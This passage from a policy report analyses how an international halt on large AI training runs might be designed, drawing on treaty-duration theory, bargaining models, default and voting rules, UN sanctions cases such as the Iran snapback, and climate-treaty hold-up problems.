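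Noise was also high, in that a government whose economy grew slowly could hardly tell whether forgoing its own nuclear industry was to blame, because the costs and benefits of nuclear power were still uncertain. The long first term and the reviews every five years gave governments time to find out. By the mid-1970s the nuclear powers had concluded that peaceful nuclear explosions, once a promised benefit of the treaty, would not be useful. France and Germany became alternative suppliers of nuclear technology, and by 1985 it was fairly clear that members could trade in civilian nuclear materials without discrimination. Interviews with delegates suggest that nearly all the parties came to the 1995 conference in favour of some kind of extension.

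Koremenos's model explains the Non-Proliferation Treaty's trial period better than it explains how that period ended. The model assumes that parties renegotiate to rebalance the gains. But in 1995 the governments that thought disarmament had fallen short got political promises, which the nuclear powers only partly kept, and nobody's legal obligations changed. Koremenos presents the case as a sign that her model is plausible and accepts that it can't test her main hypothesis.

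### Evidence from other treaties

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested the theory on a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. States chose finite terms more often when uncertainty was greater and when they were more averse to risk, and less often when the cost was higher.

Koremenos's later data set contains 234 randomly selected agreements from 1925 to 2004. One group of coders judged how uncertain the circumstances of each agreement were, and a separate group recorded its clauses, so that knowing the duration could not bias the judgement of uncertainty. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that 60 percent of the agreements involved high uncertainty and that states made most of them finite. The share of agreements with a finite term varies by subject, and in *The Continent of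 International Law* Koremenos puts it at over 80 percent for economic agreements but just over half for environmental ones.

These coders rated an agreement as highly uncertain if shocks could substantially change who gains from it or if the parties were very unsure how it would work. An AI training halt would easily meet that standard. The evidence suggests that governments would give a halt a fixed term, but it doesn't show that a fixed term would be safe. Many agreements in the sample are routine, such as US sales of surplus crops to poorer countries, and little harm follows if one of these expires a few months before its replacement is ready.

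The political scientists Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam have since argued that the design of a new agreement depends on the agreements states already have with one another, as well as on uncertainty and the other features of the problem. The United States and Russia had decades of arms control experience when they negotiated New START. The United States and China have no comparable record, so mistrust, as well as uncertainty about AI, might affect the duration of a halt between them.

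### What governments would learn during a halt

A trial period is useful only if the parties learn something from it. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that governments renegotiate treaties protecting foreign investors when they learn more about the treaties' legal and political consequences. They focus particularly on arbitration, where a government may learn what a treaty obliges it to do.

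Governments would learn some things about a halt in the same way. After a few years they would know how intrusive the inspections were, how much business their companies had lost, and how quickly better algorithms were weakening the ceiling on computation. They could then adjust the burdens, as states do in Koremenos's account.

The parties would learn much less about whether larger training runs had become safe, because the halt would forbid such runs. Researchers could still study existing systems and might find better ways to control them, but they could not check whether those methods worked on more powerful systems. After five years the parties might know exactly who had borne the costs and still disagree, for the same reasons as at the start, about whether the halt was necessary.

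This second kind of uncertainty concerns the total gain from the agreement, which Koremenos treats as known to keep her model simple. If the parties could learn that the total was negative, she notes, they would simply not renew. But if a halt prevents them from finding out, they may reach the end of a fixed term with little new information for deciding whether to renew. By her reasoning, high uncertainty about how the gains are divided favours a fixed term, and slow learning favours making the first term longer. A term of a year or two would probably be too short even to separate the effects of the halt from ordinary swings in the technology market.

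Learning can also break up an agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models agreements that either party can leave at any time and that favour one party, though nobody knows at first which one. An example is the World Trade Organization, where members discover whom the rules favour as disputes arise. A party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other side. Such agreements can end too soon or last too long, and vague terms make them last longer because the parties learn more slowly. If governments could leave a halt easily, clear evidence that it was helping a rival might end it well before the date set for renegotiation.

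### Why longer deals can be harder to reach

Duration also affects how hard governments bargain before they sign. Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states have to choose among many possible agreements before they can enforce one. In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both are worse off while they wait.

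Political scientists had long argued that cooperation is easier when states care more about the future, because a state that cheats then has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon agrees that this helps with enforcement, but a state that expects to live with the terms for decades also has more to gain by holding out for better ones. Suppose the better deal is worth one extra unit a year and the state discounts future benefits at 10 percent a year. That advantage is worth 10 units today if the deal is permanent and about 4 if it lasts five years.

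If neither state gives in immediately, the average wait for an agreement in the simplest version of the model is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

x and y are the first state's yearly benefits from its preferred deal and from the other deal, r is the discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses from having no agreement. If x is 1, y is 0, c₁ and c₂ are both 5, and r is 10 percent, the average wait is one year. Halving r to 5 percent, which means the states care more about the future, doubles the average wait to two years. Fearon also finds that when the gains from cooperation are time-limited, states settle sooner if those gains will last for a shorter time.

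Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested whether finite terms shorten negotiations, using a random sample of agreements from different subject areas. Agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as finite-term and other short-term agreements. They conclude that negotiators can reach agreement faster by accepting a less durable deal.

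The result fits Fearon's theory, but governments do not assign terms at random. They may give short terms to routine agreements that they would have settled quickly anyway, and make large, ambitious treaties permanent. So the finding is some evidence that a five-year halt would be quicker to negotiate than a permanent one, but it does not show that the shorter halt would take half as long to negotiate.

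Fearon acknowledges that his result depends partly on there being only two possible deals. If states can offer any compromise and know each other's interests, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement, however much the states care about the future. If they do not know each other's interests, the models' predictions conflict. A fixed term reduces the incentive to hold out only if the parties expect to reopen the terms later. If they expect to renew the halt unchanged every five years, they will bargain over the first version almost as hard as over a permanent one.

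A quick agreement on AI would be valuable because developers would go on training larger systems during negotiations. In Fearon's model, heavy losses from delay push states towards agreement, but a state that loses less can hold out longer and tends to get the deal it wants. A government that thought its companies were winning might see little to lose from delay, whatever the danger to everyone else.

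A short halt would also be harder to enforce if nobody expected it to continue, since a party that cheated would have little future cooperation to lose. Koremenos suggests planned renegotiation to address this problem. The initial terms matter less if the parties can change them later, and the prospect of future cooperation still deters cheating. This works only if the parties believe that the halt will probably continue, even though its terms might change.

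### Whether a short term is a weak commitment

A government that signs a treaty for only five years may be as serious as one that signs for good. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko used the survival of American agreements to measure how firmly the parties had committed themselves. Koremenos replied in 2019 that in uncertain conditions a finite term is often what makes a commitment credible, because the parties are more likely to keep a promise that stays in their interest for as long as it lasts.

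Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which used export quotas to raise and stabilize prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large market shares, but African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. A fixed term made a deal possible, and the parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent under the 1983 one. The United States, which mainly wanted to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, would probably not have joined a permanent scheme.

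The United States eventually left the coffee agreement. Koremenos counts this as a success because the problems that had prompted the agreement were gone, and she compares it to ending medical treatment once a broken limb has healed. She adds that a permanent treaty can require less of a state than a temporary one. The United States has ratified human rights treaties of unlimited duration that are vague and require little change in its behaviour, whereas the temporary coffee agreements required a real departure from free trade.

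By the same reasoning, a strict five-year halt might be a more serious commitment than a permanent one with a high ceiling and loose inspections. Governments might also comply with it more faithfully, since they could tolerate terms they disliked until the next renegotiation.

The coffee agreements are an imperfect guide to a training halt, because their parties could settle a dispute by moving a few percentage points of quota from one country to another. A ban on large training runs has no comparable quota to divide, although governments could bargain over related matters such as access to existing models or the burden of inspections. A new coffee agreement could also repair the damage done by a gap between agreements, whereas if a halt lapsed for even a few months, developers might train systems that no later agreement could undo.

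### Rising powers and the position of China

Koremenos's model holds the two states' bargaining power constant across negotiations, a doubtful assumption for AI. If power shifts, the stronger party can demand a better share when the term ends, so the fixed term gives the weaker party less insurance. Koremenos accepts that states would then choose renegotiation less often.

Such shifts also affect which treaties states will sign. A state that expects to grow stronger could get better terms later, so it gives up more than others by joining a treaty that is costly to leave. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010), such a state will often demand either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal clause or an expiry date.

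Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) that Beijing will not agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to reach a mutual agreement.

Their argument concerns an agreement on pace, but it applies more strongly to a permanent halt. If American companies had the most capable systems when the halt began, and nobody could train larger ones, the ban would tend to preserve their lead. Chinese developers might narrow the gap with better algorithms, but they could not overtake their rivals by using more computing power. An expiry date would let China's leaders accept second place as temporary.

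The same expiry date might make the halt unacceptable in Washington. If American officials thought China would spend five years building up its chip industry and then resume training from a stronger position, they would want either a longer halt or none. But if American companies would have pulled further ahead without a halt, the United States is the rising state and should want an easy exit. Each government's preference therefore depends on where it expects to stand when the term ends, and the two governments' expectations may be incompatible.

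Outside experts disagree about those expectations too. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who think China would win the race if the United States slowed down misread Beijing's capabilities. If Vagle is right, Washington has less to fear from a long halt, but China has more reason to object to one that fixes its position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* expresses doubt about any strong agreement, arguing that Beijing shows little willingness to make or keep robust commitments on AI safety.

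Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, take the more hopeful view that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Even if both governments want a halt, however, they could still hold out over its length, as the states in Fearon's model do. An early expiry date is one concession that might resolve the dispute, but a rising state may accept a larger share of the benefits instead. China might therefore agree to a longer halt in return for better access to advanced chips or existing American models, although Washington has so far been reducing its access to chips.

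## How the default and the voting rule together decide who has leverage

Whatever length governments choose for a halt, they will bargain again when its term runs out or when some of them want to lift it. Each government's leverage then depends on what happens if the talks fail.

Economists call that outcome the reversion point, or fallback. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out its effect on local referendums in which a public body, such as a school board, proposes a budget and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, the district gets an amount fixed in law, which may be last year's budget or nothing. The board wants to spend as much as it can, and nobody else may make a proposal.

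Suppose the decisive voter wants a school budget of $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is zero, this voter will accept anything up to $20 million, because spending double is no worse than having no schools. If the fallback is $6 million, the board can get at most $14 million. If the fallback is $10 million or more, the voter will reject any increase. So most voters may do better when the board can raise some tax without their approval, a result Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly perverse.

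They also describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If a new bridge is worth building, its best size should not depend on the condition of the old one. But in their model, voters will approve more spending the worse the old bridge is, and if it is bad enough, a majority will approve a price that every voter thinks is too high.

Oregon changed its fallback in 1987, which allowed a test of the fallback's effect. Before then, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed budget often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, it kept at least the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this safety net sharply limited school boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

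In the 1970s members of Congress wanted federal programmes to face a fresh authorization at least every five years, to get rid of the useless ones. Drawing on their model, Romer and Rosenthal warned that these expiry dates could strengthen the agencies whose programmes most legislators were unwilling to lose. An agency that drafts its own renewal can ask for more money when the alternative is no programme at all.

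If an AI halt lapses by default, its strongest supporters could be in a similar position. They might accept poor terms because they fear a return to unlimited training. Any party can usually make a proposal at a treaty conference, unlike in a school referendum, but a government whose consent the others need can still demand concessions.

Suppose a cautious government and an ambitious one must both agree to override the default. The cautious government would gain 10 units from five more years of the halt, and the ambitious one would lose 2. Under a lapse default, the ambitious government will renew only for concessions worth at least 2, and it can hold out for nearly 10. If they settle on 6, each ends up 4 better off than with no halt. Under a persistence default, the cautious government can refuse to lift the halt, so it keeps its 10 and the ambitious government loses 2. The halt continues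 in both cases, but the ambitious government ends up 6 units better off under the lapse default.

That assumes the two governments reach a bargain. If the ambitious government overestimates what the other will offer, a halt with a lapse default ends even though both could have gained from renewing it. A persistence default can also keep a halt in place when both could gain from a deal to end it. If the halt were worth only 2 to the cautious government and harmed the ambitious one by 10, they would be better off overall ending it, but the ambitious government would have to compensate the cautious one for agreeing.

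### When the default changes the outcome

With many parties, leverage also depends on how many of them must agree. Let s be the share of parties that want the halt to continue, and let q be the share needed to change the default. Assume for now that every party votes either to keep the halt or to end it.

Under a lapse default, supporters of the halt have to reach the threshold, so it continues if s ≥ q. Under a persistence default, opponents have to reach it, so the halt continues if 1 − s < q. When q is above one half, some levels of support are too low to renew a halt but high enough to stop opponents from lifting it. The two defaults give different outcomes in this range:

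1 − q < s < q

The table applies this to a treaty with 100 parties, of which 55 want the halt to continue and 45 want it to end.

| Votes needed to change the default | Result under a lapse default | Result under a persistence default | Number of supporters for which the results differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (simple majority) | Continues | Continues | 50 only |
| 67 (two-thirds) | Ends | Continues | 34 to 66 |
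| 100 (unanimity) | Ends | Continues | 1 to 99 |

The default decides the outcome when neither the parties that want to extend the halt nor those that want to end it have enough votes to win. Under a simple majority rule, this happens only in an exact tie. Under a two-thirds rule, it happens in about a third of all possible divisions of the vote, and under a three-quarters rule, the share needed to change whaling limits, in about half. Under unanimity, the default decides unless all the parties agree.

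A high threshold therefore protects the default, whether that is for the halt to lapse or to continue. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 governments can block an extension if the halt lapses by default, or block its termination if it continues by default. Negotiators who want a halt to be hard to end might ask for a two-thirds vote on its future because that sounds demanding, but if the halt lapses by default, the rule makes it easier to end.

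Negotiators could avoid most of this by requiring only a simple majority of the votes cast. If the rule instead requires a majority of all the parties, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's did in 1995, the problem returns when parties are absent or abstain. Suppose that 20 of the 100 parties stay away or abstain, 45 vote to continue the halt and 35 vote to end it. Neither side has 51 votes, so the halt ends under a lapse default and continues under a persistence default. With 20 parties not voting, the outcome depends on the default whenever the halt has between 30 and 50 votes. Each further absence or abstention widens that range by one vote.

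Under that rule, a government that likes the default can help it by doing nothing. A government that wanted a halt to lapse, but did not want to be seen voting for more dangerous AI, could abstain and blame the lack of a majority.

The calculation assumes a yes-or-no vote and leaves out compromises. Governments at an extension conference might also consider a shorter halt or a higher ceiling, and some opponents of an unchanged halt would vote for a looser one. Within the range, the default therefore gives one side more leverage in the bargaining but does not settle the result.

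### Why the United States and China would each have a veto

Counting votes also gives every party equal weight, although a halt would mean little if the United States or China withdrew. If the United States were the only one of 100 parties to vote against extending a halt, it could give notice and leave, and China would probably follow.

The text may require only 51 votes, but in practice the halt survives only if both Washington and Beijing want it to, just as it would under a unanimity rule between the two with a lapse default. The smaller states could not easily end a halt that both governments wanted to keep. If 60 of them voted to lift it, the United States and China could continue to restrain their developers under a bilateral agreement, at least until another country could train comparable systems. As chips and expertise spread, more governments would gain this kind of veto.

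The written default would still matter to the two governments, because letting a halt lapse is easier than leaving one. Let v be the value of the halt to a government, compared with having no halt, and let k be the burden of leaving, including the delay of the notice period, the blame and any penalties. Under a lapse default, the government refuses to renew if v is below zero. Under a persistence default, it leaves only if v is below −k. A government with v = −3 and k = 5 therefore stays in a halt that persists, but refuses to renew one that is about to lapse.

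The default also changes a state's bargaining position. If the halt expires unless renewed, a state that loses 3 under it can credibly demand compensation for renewing it, but if the halt continues by default, the state's threat to leave isn't credible until its losses exceed 5. If the state would lose nothing by leaving, the two defaults give it the same power.

Nobody knows how large k would be for a great power. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, so blame alone will probably not keep a government in the treaty if it badly wants to leave. A persistence default would do more to keep in a government that was only mildly dissatisfied, or one whose leaders could not agree to withdraw.

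### Governments that look ahead

So far we have assumed that each government votes according to whether it wants the halt now. Under a persistence default, though, the decision also becomes the fallback for the next vote. Economists call this an endogenous status quo because the negotiators' own decisions determine it.

*Running against the status quo* (Ingberman, 1985) presents an early model of repeated referendums in which the result of each vote becomes the default for the next, but it assumes that voters consider only the current vote. In later models, voters look ahead and are more reluctant to change anything. The economists Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper showed in 2016 that negotiators whose preferences change over time disagree more often when each agreement becomes the next default than when the default is fixed. Under some conditions, they never reach agreement.

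A government might refuse to sign a halt that it could not later end on its own. Suppose the ambitious government expects to gain 1 from a halt this year. Next year it is equally likely to gain 1 again or to lose 5, perhaps because its companies will have found a profitable use for larger models. The cautious government will always want the halt to continue. If the halt stays in force until both governments vote to lift it, the ambitious government expects to gain 1 this year and lose an average of 2 next year, so it refuses to sign. If the halt lapses after a year unless both renew it, the ambitious government can let it lapse when another year would cause it a loss. It then expects to gain 1 this year and an average of 0.5 next year, so it signs.

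Foresight can also keep a halt in place when it currently benefits neither government. For example, safety research may have gone so well that the halt now leaves each government worse off by 1 a year. The cautious government thinks there is an even chance that a new danger will appear next year, which would make a halt worth 6 to it, but it expects the ambitious government to refuse to start another halt if this one is lifted. Keeping the halt means losing 1 now for an even chance of gaining 6, an expected net gain of 2, so the cautious government refuses to lift it.

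The cautious government would accept a suspension if the halt came back automatically the following year. It would avoid the halt's drawbacks this year and still be protected if the danger appeared. The ambitious government would also prefer a suspension to an unbroken halt. So governments might agree to relax a restriction only if they don't need each other's consent to restore it.

Voters who look ahead can also restrain a powerful proposer. In some bargaining models where the proposer can reopen a deal after it has passed, voters protect one another's benefits because each wants to keep a strong position for the next round. Smaller parties to a halt might likewise resist a renewal that took inspection rights or access to AI models from a few of them, even if the rest lost nothing at first.

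### The reverse veto

The UN Security Council has dealt with these problems for decades because it imposes some measures for a fixed period and others without an end date. A substantive resolution needs votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members and fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) votes against it.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can use its veto to keep an existing measure in force as well as to block a new one. If a resolution imposes sanctions with no expiry date, lifting them takes another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto". He thought it damaged the Council's legitimacy, since one government could keep a measure in force after most of the others had stopped supporting it. He proposed that the resolution creating a measure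 include a different voting rule for ending it, so that no permanent member could prolong it alone.

The sanctions on Iraq are the best-known example. The Council imposed them with no end date in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. As the harm to Iraqi civilians mounted, France, Russia and China came to favour easing them, but the United States and Britain could veto any change. The general ban on trade lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the Iraqi government.

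Critics of open-ended sanctions concluded that such measures should expire unless the Security Council renewed them. Supporters would then have to show periodically that the sanctions were still doing some good. The critics also thought a time limit would give the target more reason to comply. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction, which left the Iraqi government with little to gain by meeting them. The Council began to use time limits more often in 2000. That May it imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were fighting a border war, and it let the embargo expire after they had made peace.

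The same concern applies to an AI halt that every party must agree to lift. If one government seemed determined never to agree, the others would have less reason to pay for the safety research or inspections meant to make lifting it possible. But a time limit only transfers the veto to a different government, since any permanent member that sympathizes with the target can block renewal.

### North Korea: the sanctions stayed and the monitors left

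The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the Council created the eight-member panel in 2009 to help its sanctions committee by analysing information on how governments were carrying out the sanctions.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. *Russia's Veto* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Russia cast the only vote against and China abstained. The other thirteen members voted in favour, well over the nine votes needed, but the mandate expired at the end of April.

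Russia could not have ended the sanctions in the same way, because lifting them would have required nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. Before the vote, Russia had tried to make the sanctions subject to annual renewal too, which would have given it the same power over them as it had over the panel, but the Western members refused.

The veto still weakened the sanctions. By then Russia was receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and the panel had been investigating such transfers. The United States and ten allies set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. But it does not report on the Council's behalf, and governments that distrust Washington can dismiss its findings more easily than the panel's.

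### Iran: the sanctions returned without a vote to impose them

The UN Security Council deliberately reversed the default for its sanctions on Iran. In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Like the cautious government in the example, the Western governments worried that if they lifted the sanctions and Iran then broke the deal, Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore them.

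The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) ended earlier sanctions on Iran but let governments reverse this for ten years, until 18 October 2025. During that time, a participant in the nuclear deal could notify the Council that another was failing to perform its commitments. If the Council did not pass a resolution within thirty days to continue the relief, the old sanctions returned, which diplomats called snapback. *Iran Sanctions, UN Security Council Resolution 2231, and the Path to Snapback* (2025), from the American advocacy think tank JINSA, explains that any permanent member could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions on its own.

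France, Germany and Britain started the process in August 2025 and used the threat to bargain. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with international inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors' agency in Cairo on 9 September. France replied that Iran was still not being open about where it kept 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the governments reached no deal.

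The Security Council voted on 19 September on whether to continue sanctions relief for Iran. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Relief needed nine votes in favour to continue (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, to 18 April 2026, to allow more time for talks. It failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

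An ordinary resolution to impose these sanctions would almost certainly have failed too, because Russia and China would have vetoed it. Neither side had the votes to change the default, so the default determined the result.

The losing side argued that the process had never legally begun. Before the first vote, Russia said there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" for snapback and called the three European governments chronic violators of the deal. China said that Council members disagreed deeply about whether anyone had validly invoked the mechanism, and traced the crisis to the American withdrawal in 2018. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called any revival of the sanctions "null and void", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). At the same meeting, Russia's delegate said that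 "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and that Resolution 2231 would simply end on 18 October.

A document that the United Nations (2025) circulated among its members sets out the legal case in more detail. It argues that the Council made the nuclear deal binding by attaching it to the resolution, that the United States breached the resolution by withdrawing from the deal and restoring sanctions, and that the Europeans breached it by not fully keeping their commitments. It also argues that governments had to exhaust the deal's dispute procedure before turning to the Council. Britain answered that snapback required only a notification from a participant that believed another had seriously failed to meet its commitments.

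The wording favours Britain, though governments had already disputed who could trigger snapback. The United States tried to in 2020, after it had left the deal, and most Council members refused to recognize the attempt. The three European governments had stayed in the deal, so they had a much better claim to be participants.

Russia and China still do not accept that the sanctions are back. At a Council meeting on 9 June 2026 about the revived sanctions committee, Russia accused other members of violating earlier Council decisions (UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026)). Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026) reports that the return of the sanctions was also supposed to revive a panel of experts, but members had to choose the experts by consensus and never did. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's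 mandate, with eleven members in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia again said Resolution 2231 had expired, while France maintained that snapback had legally restored the older resolutions.

A default can therefore settle what the law is, at least for those who accept that it applies, but it cannot make governments carry it out. Snapback also depended on a judgement that Iran was not meeting its commitments, which gave opponents of snapback more to dispute than a simple date would have.

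The sanctions on North Korea and Iran needed no further vote, but the monitors did, so Russia could remove the monitors. An AI halt would have the same weakness if the ban on training continued by default while the inspectors' mandate or budget needed regular approval. Opponents could leave the ban in place but make violations much harder to detect.

### The European Union: a majority changes the default

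Governments sometimes change the default while a measure is in force. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. The freeze was part of a wider set of economic sanctions that all 27 members had to renew every six months. It had a lapse default with q at 100 percent, so any one government could end it by refusing to renew it.

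Hungary, which was on better terms with Moscow than most members, made use of this. In January 2025 it threatened to block renewal of the sanctions, and it gave way only after the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued a statement on protecting energy supplies. Renewal mattered even more later that year, when EU leaders were considering a large loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen assets. If a single veto had released them, the lenders could have lost their security.

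On 12 December 2025 the EU adopted a separate ban on returning the assets to Russia, which does not need renewing every six months. It used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population). Hungary and Slovakia voted against. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, called the procedure unlawful because it bypassed the unanimity rule. A week later the leaders dropped the loan plan and agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead, but the ban remained in force.

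The EU changed both the default and the voting rule. Before December, supporters of the freeze needed all 27 governments to extend it, whereas now its opponents need a qualified majority to end it. If the EU had made the freeze permanent but kept the unanimity rule, Estonia or any other member could have blocked its removal indefinitely.

The Commission also gained influence. Under Article 122 the member governments act on its proposals and can normally amend them only by unanimity. If the Commission proposes releasing some of the assets as part of a peace settlement, it will be in much the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's school board, because the assets will stay fully frozen if the proposal fails.

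The majority could overcome Hungary's veto because EU law provided a second procedure with a lower voting threshold. A treaty halting AI training would probably have no such alternative. If it required unanimity for renewal and one party refused, the others could sign a new treaty, but they could not bind the holdout, so the new treaty would be of little use if the holdout was the United States or China.

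## What parties do as an expiry date approaches

A government that knows when a halt will end has years to prepare, and its preparations can change the bargaining and the danger. Graham worried that a fixed term for the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have this effect. Economists have analysed it most fully for climate treaties, where an approaching deadline makes countries invest too little in clean energy. In an AI halt, a deadline would probably make them build too many data centres.

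### Why clean energy suffers before climate talks

The economist Bård Harstad models countries that repeatedly choose how much to invest in clean technology and then how much to emit. A country's energy use is y = g + R, where g is energy from fossil fuels, which also measures its emissions, and R is the energy it can produce from clean sources such as windmills. Each country benefits from using energy, pays for new clean sources, and suffers from the total stock of greenhouse gases. A treaty can cap g but leaves investment to each government, partly because other countries can hardly verify what a government spends on research.

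Suppose ten countries are about to negotiate new caps. A country with many windmills can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to cut more. In the model, the bargain gives every country the same energy use. If one country adds ten units of clean energy and total emissions stay the same, its emission allowance falls by nine units and each of the other nine countries gains one. The country has paid for ten units of clean energy, but its own energy use rises by only one. A country that foresees this builds fewer windmills, which economists call a hold-up problem.

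Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, quantifies the effect. Let k be the cost of a unit of clean capacity, q the share of it that survives into the next period, δ the weight a country gives to that period, and n the number of countries. If the treaty has already fixed the next period's caps, the country treats the unit as costing k(1 − δq), because capacity that survives saves it money later. If the next caps are still open, it treats the cost as k(1 − δq/n), because it will have to share the later saving with the other countries. With k at 100, δq at 0.6 and ten countries, the cost is 40 in the middle of a treaty and 94 just before it ends, so many projects that were worthwhile a few years earlier no longer are.

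Under a treaty covering several periods, investment stays at the efficient level until the last period, when it drops. *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (Harstad 2010), the working paper behind Harstad's 2012 article on climate contracts, concludes that the caps should tighten towards the end to push countries into investing anyway. For the same reason, a short treaty should be stricter than a long one.

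Harstad (2016), in *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, finds that short-term agreements can leave every country worse off than no agreement, because countries invest less before each negotiation and this loss outweighs the benefit of lower emissions. This is more likely when there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting.

### The treaty length these models recommend

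A longer treaty postpones the drop in investment, but it also commits countries to caps that may turn out to be wrong, since nobody knows what emissions ought to be in several decades. In Harstad's model, the best length is therefore shorter when the future is more uncertain and longer when hold-up does more damage. If the treaty could tie its caps to events that everyone can verify, uncertainty would not matter and the treaty could last forever.

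In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Designing Climate Treaties* (2015), however, Harstad recommends commitments that stay in force indefinitely unless all signatories agree to change them, rather than commitments that expire. Trade agreements work in a similar way, since they seldom expire but governments often renegotiate them. If talks fail, the old caps still apply. A country without clean technology would find those caps hard to meet and would bargain from a weak position, so it has a reason to invest in it beforehand. In this report's terms, his proposal is a persistence default with regular renegotiation.

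*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad 2016) models a treaty whose members choose its length after they see who has joined. If a country they expected to join has stayed out, they may sign a short treaty in the hope that it joins the next one. But a short treaty creates a hold-up problem: members invest less in green technology because they expect that having it would lead others to demand larger cuts from them in the next negotiation. Emissions rise as a result, which also hurts the country that stayed out and makes staying out less attractive.

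The threat can greatly increase membership. In the simplest models of this kind, no more than three countries join a treaty, because any further member would do better by leaving the effort to the others. Harstad's 2024 chapter gives a formula for the largest stable membership when duration is open. If countries value the next period at 90 percent of the present one, and clean technology is about as costly as using less energy, up to 21 countries will join. If technology is twice as costly, the number falls to four. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add that if countries can cheaply buy technology that is quick to install, the hold-up problem weakens and a large membership is no longer stable. Large membership therefore depends on conditions that may be rare.

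### Why an AI deadline would encourage building

If the halt lapses by default when talks fail, governments have two reasons to build more AI chips as the expiry date approaches. A government with a large stock of chips has less to fear from failed talks, so it can ask for more in return for renewing the halt. It would also be better placed if the halt did end. A climate deadline instead pushes countries to build fewer windmills. The effects differ because windmills make an emissions cap easier to live with, whereas AI chips are worth most when a training cap disappears.

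Suppose a batch of chips costs 100. It will be worth 150 if large training runs become legal, and 60 if they don't, because developers can still use the chips to run existing models. Buying the chips is profitable on average if the chance that the halt expires is above four in nine. A government that sees its rival buying chips may conclude that expiry has become more likely, and buy some for that reason alone.

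This resembles competition between companies more than climate policy. Harstad notes that companies typically build more capacity than they need to gain an advantage, and that in one model they invest more when they anticipate merger talks. Finke expects developers to prepare similarly if they are confident that a halt will not be renewed, and suggests that governments might have to extend the restrictions to cover these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

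Parts of the climate models still apply to a halt on AI training. Research on AI safety benefits every country, including those that pay nothing for it, so governments would tend to underfund it, much as they underfund windmills in those models. Spare chips also give their owner less leverage if the halt stays in force when talks fail than if it lapses.

In a climate treaty, the tight default that Harstad recommends encourages countries to find ways of living within the cap, which is the treaty's purpose. But the equivalent under a training halt is developing better algorithms, so a strict halt that seems likely to last would encourage research that weakens the halt.

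### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1937

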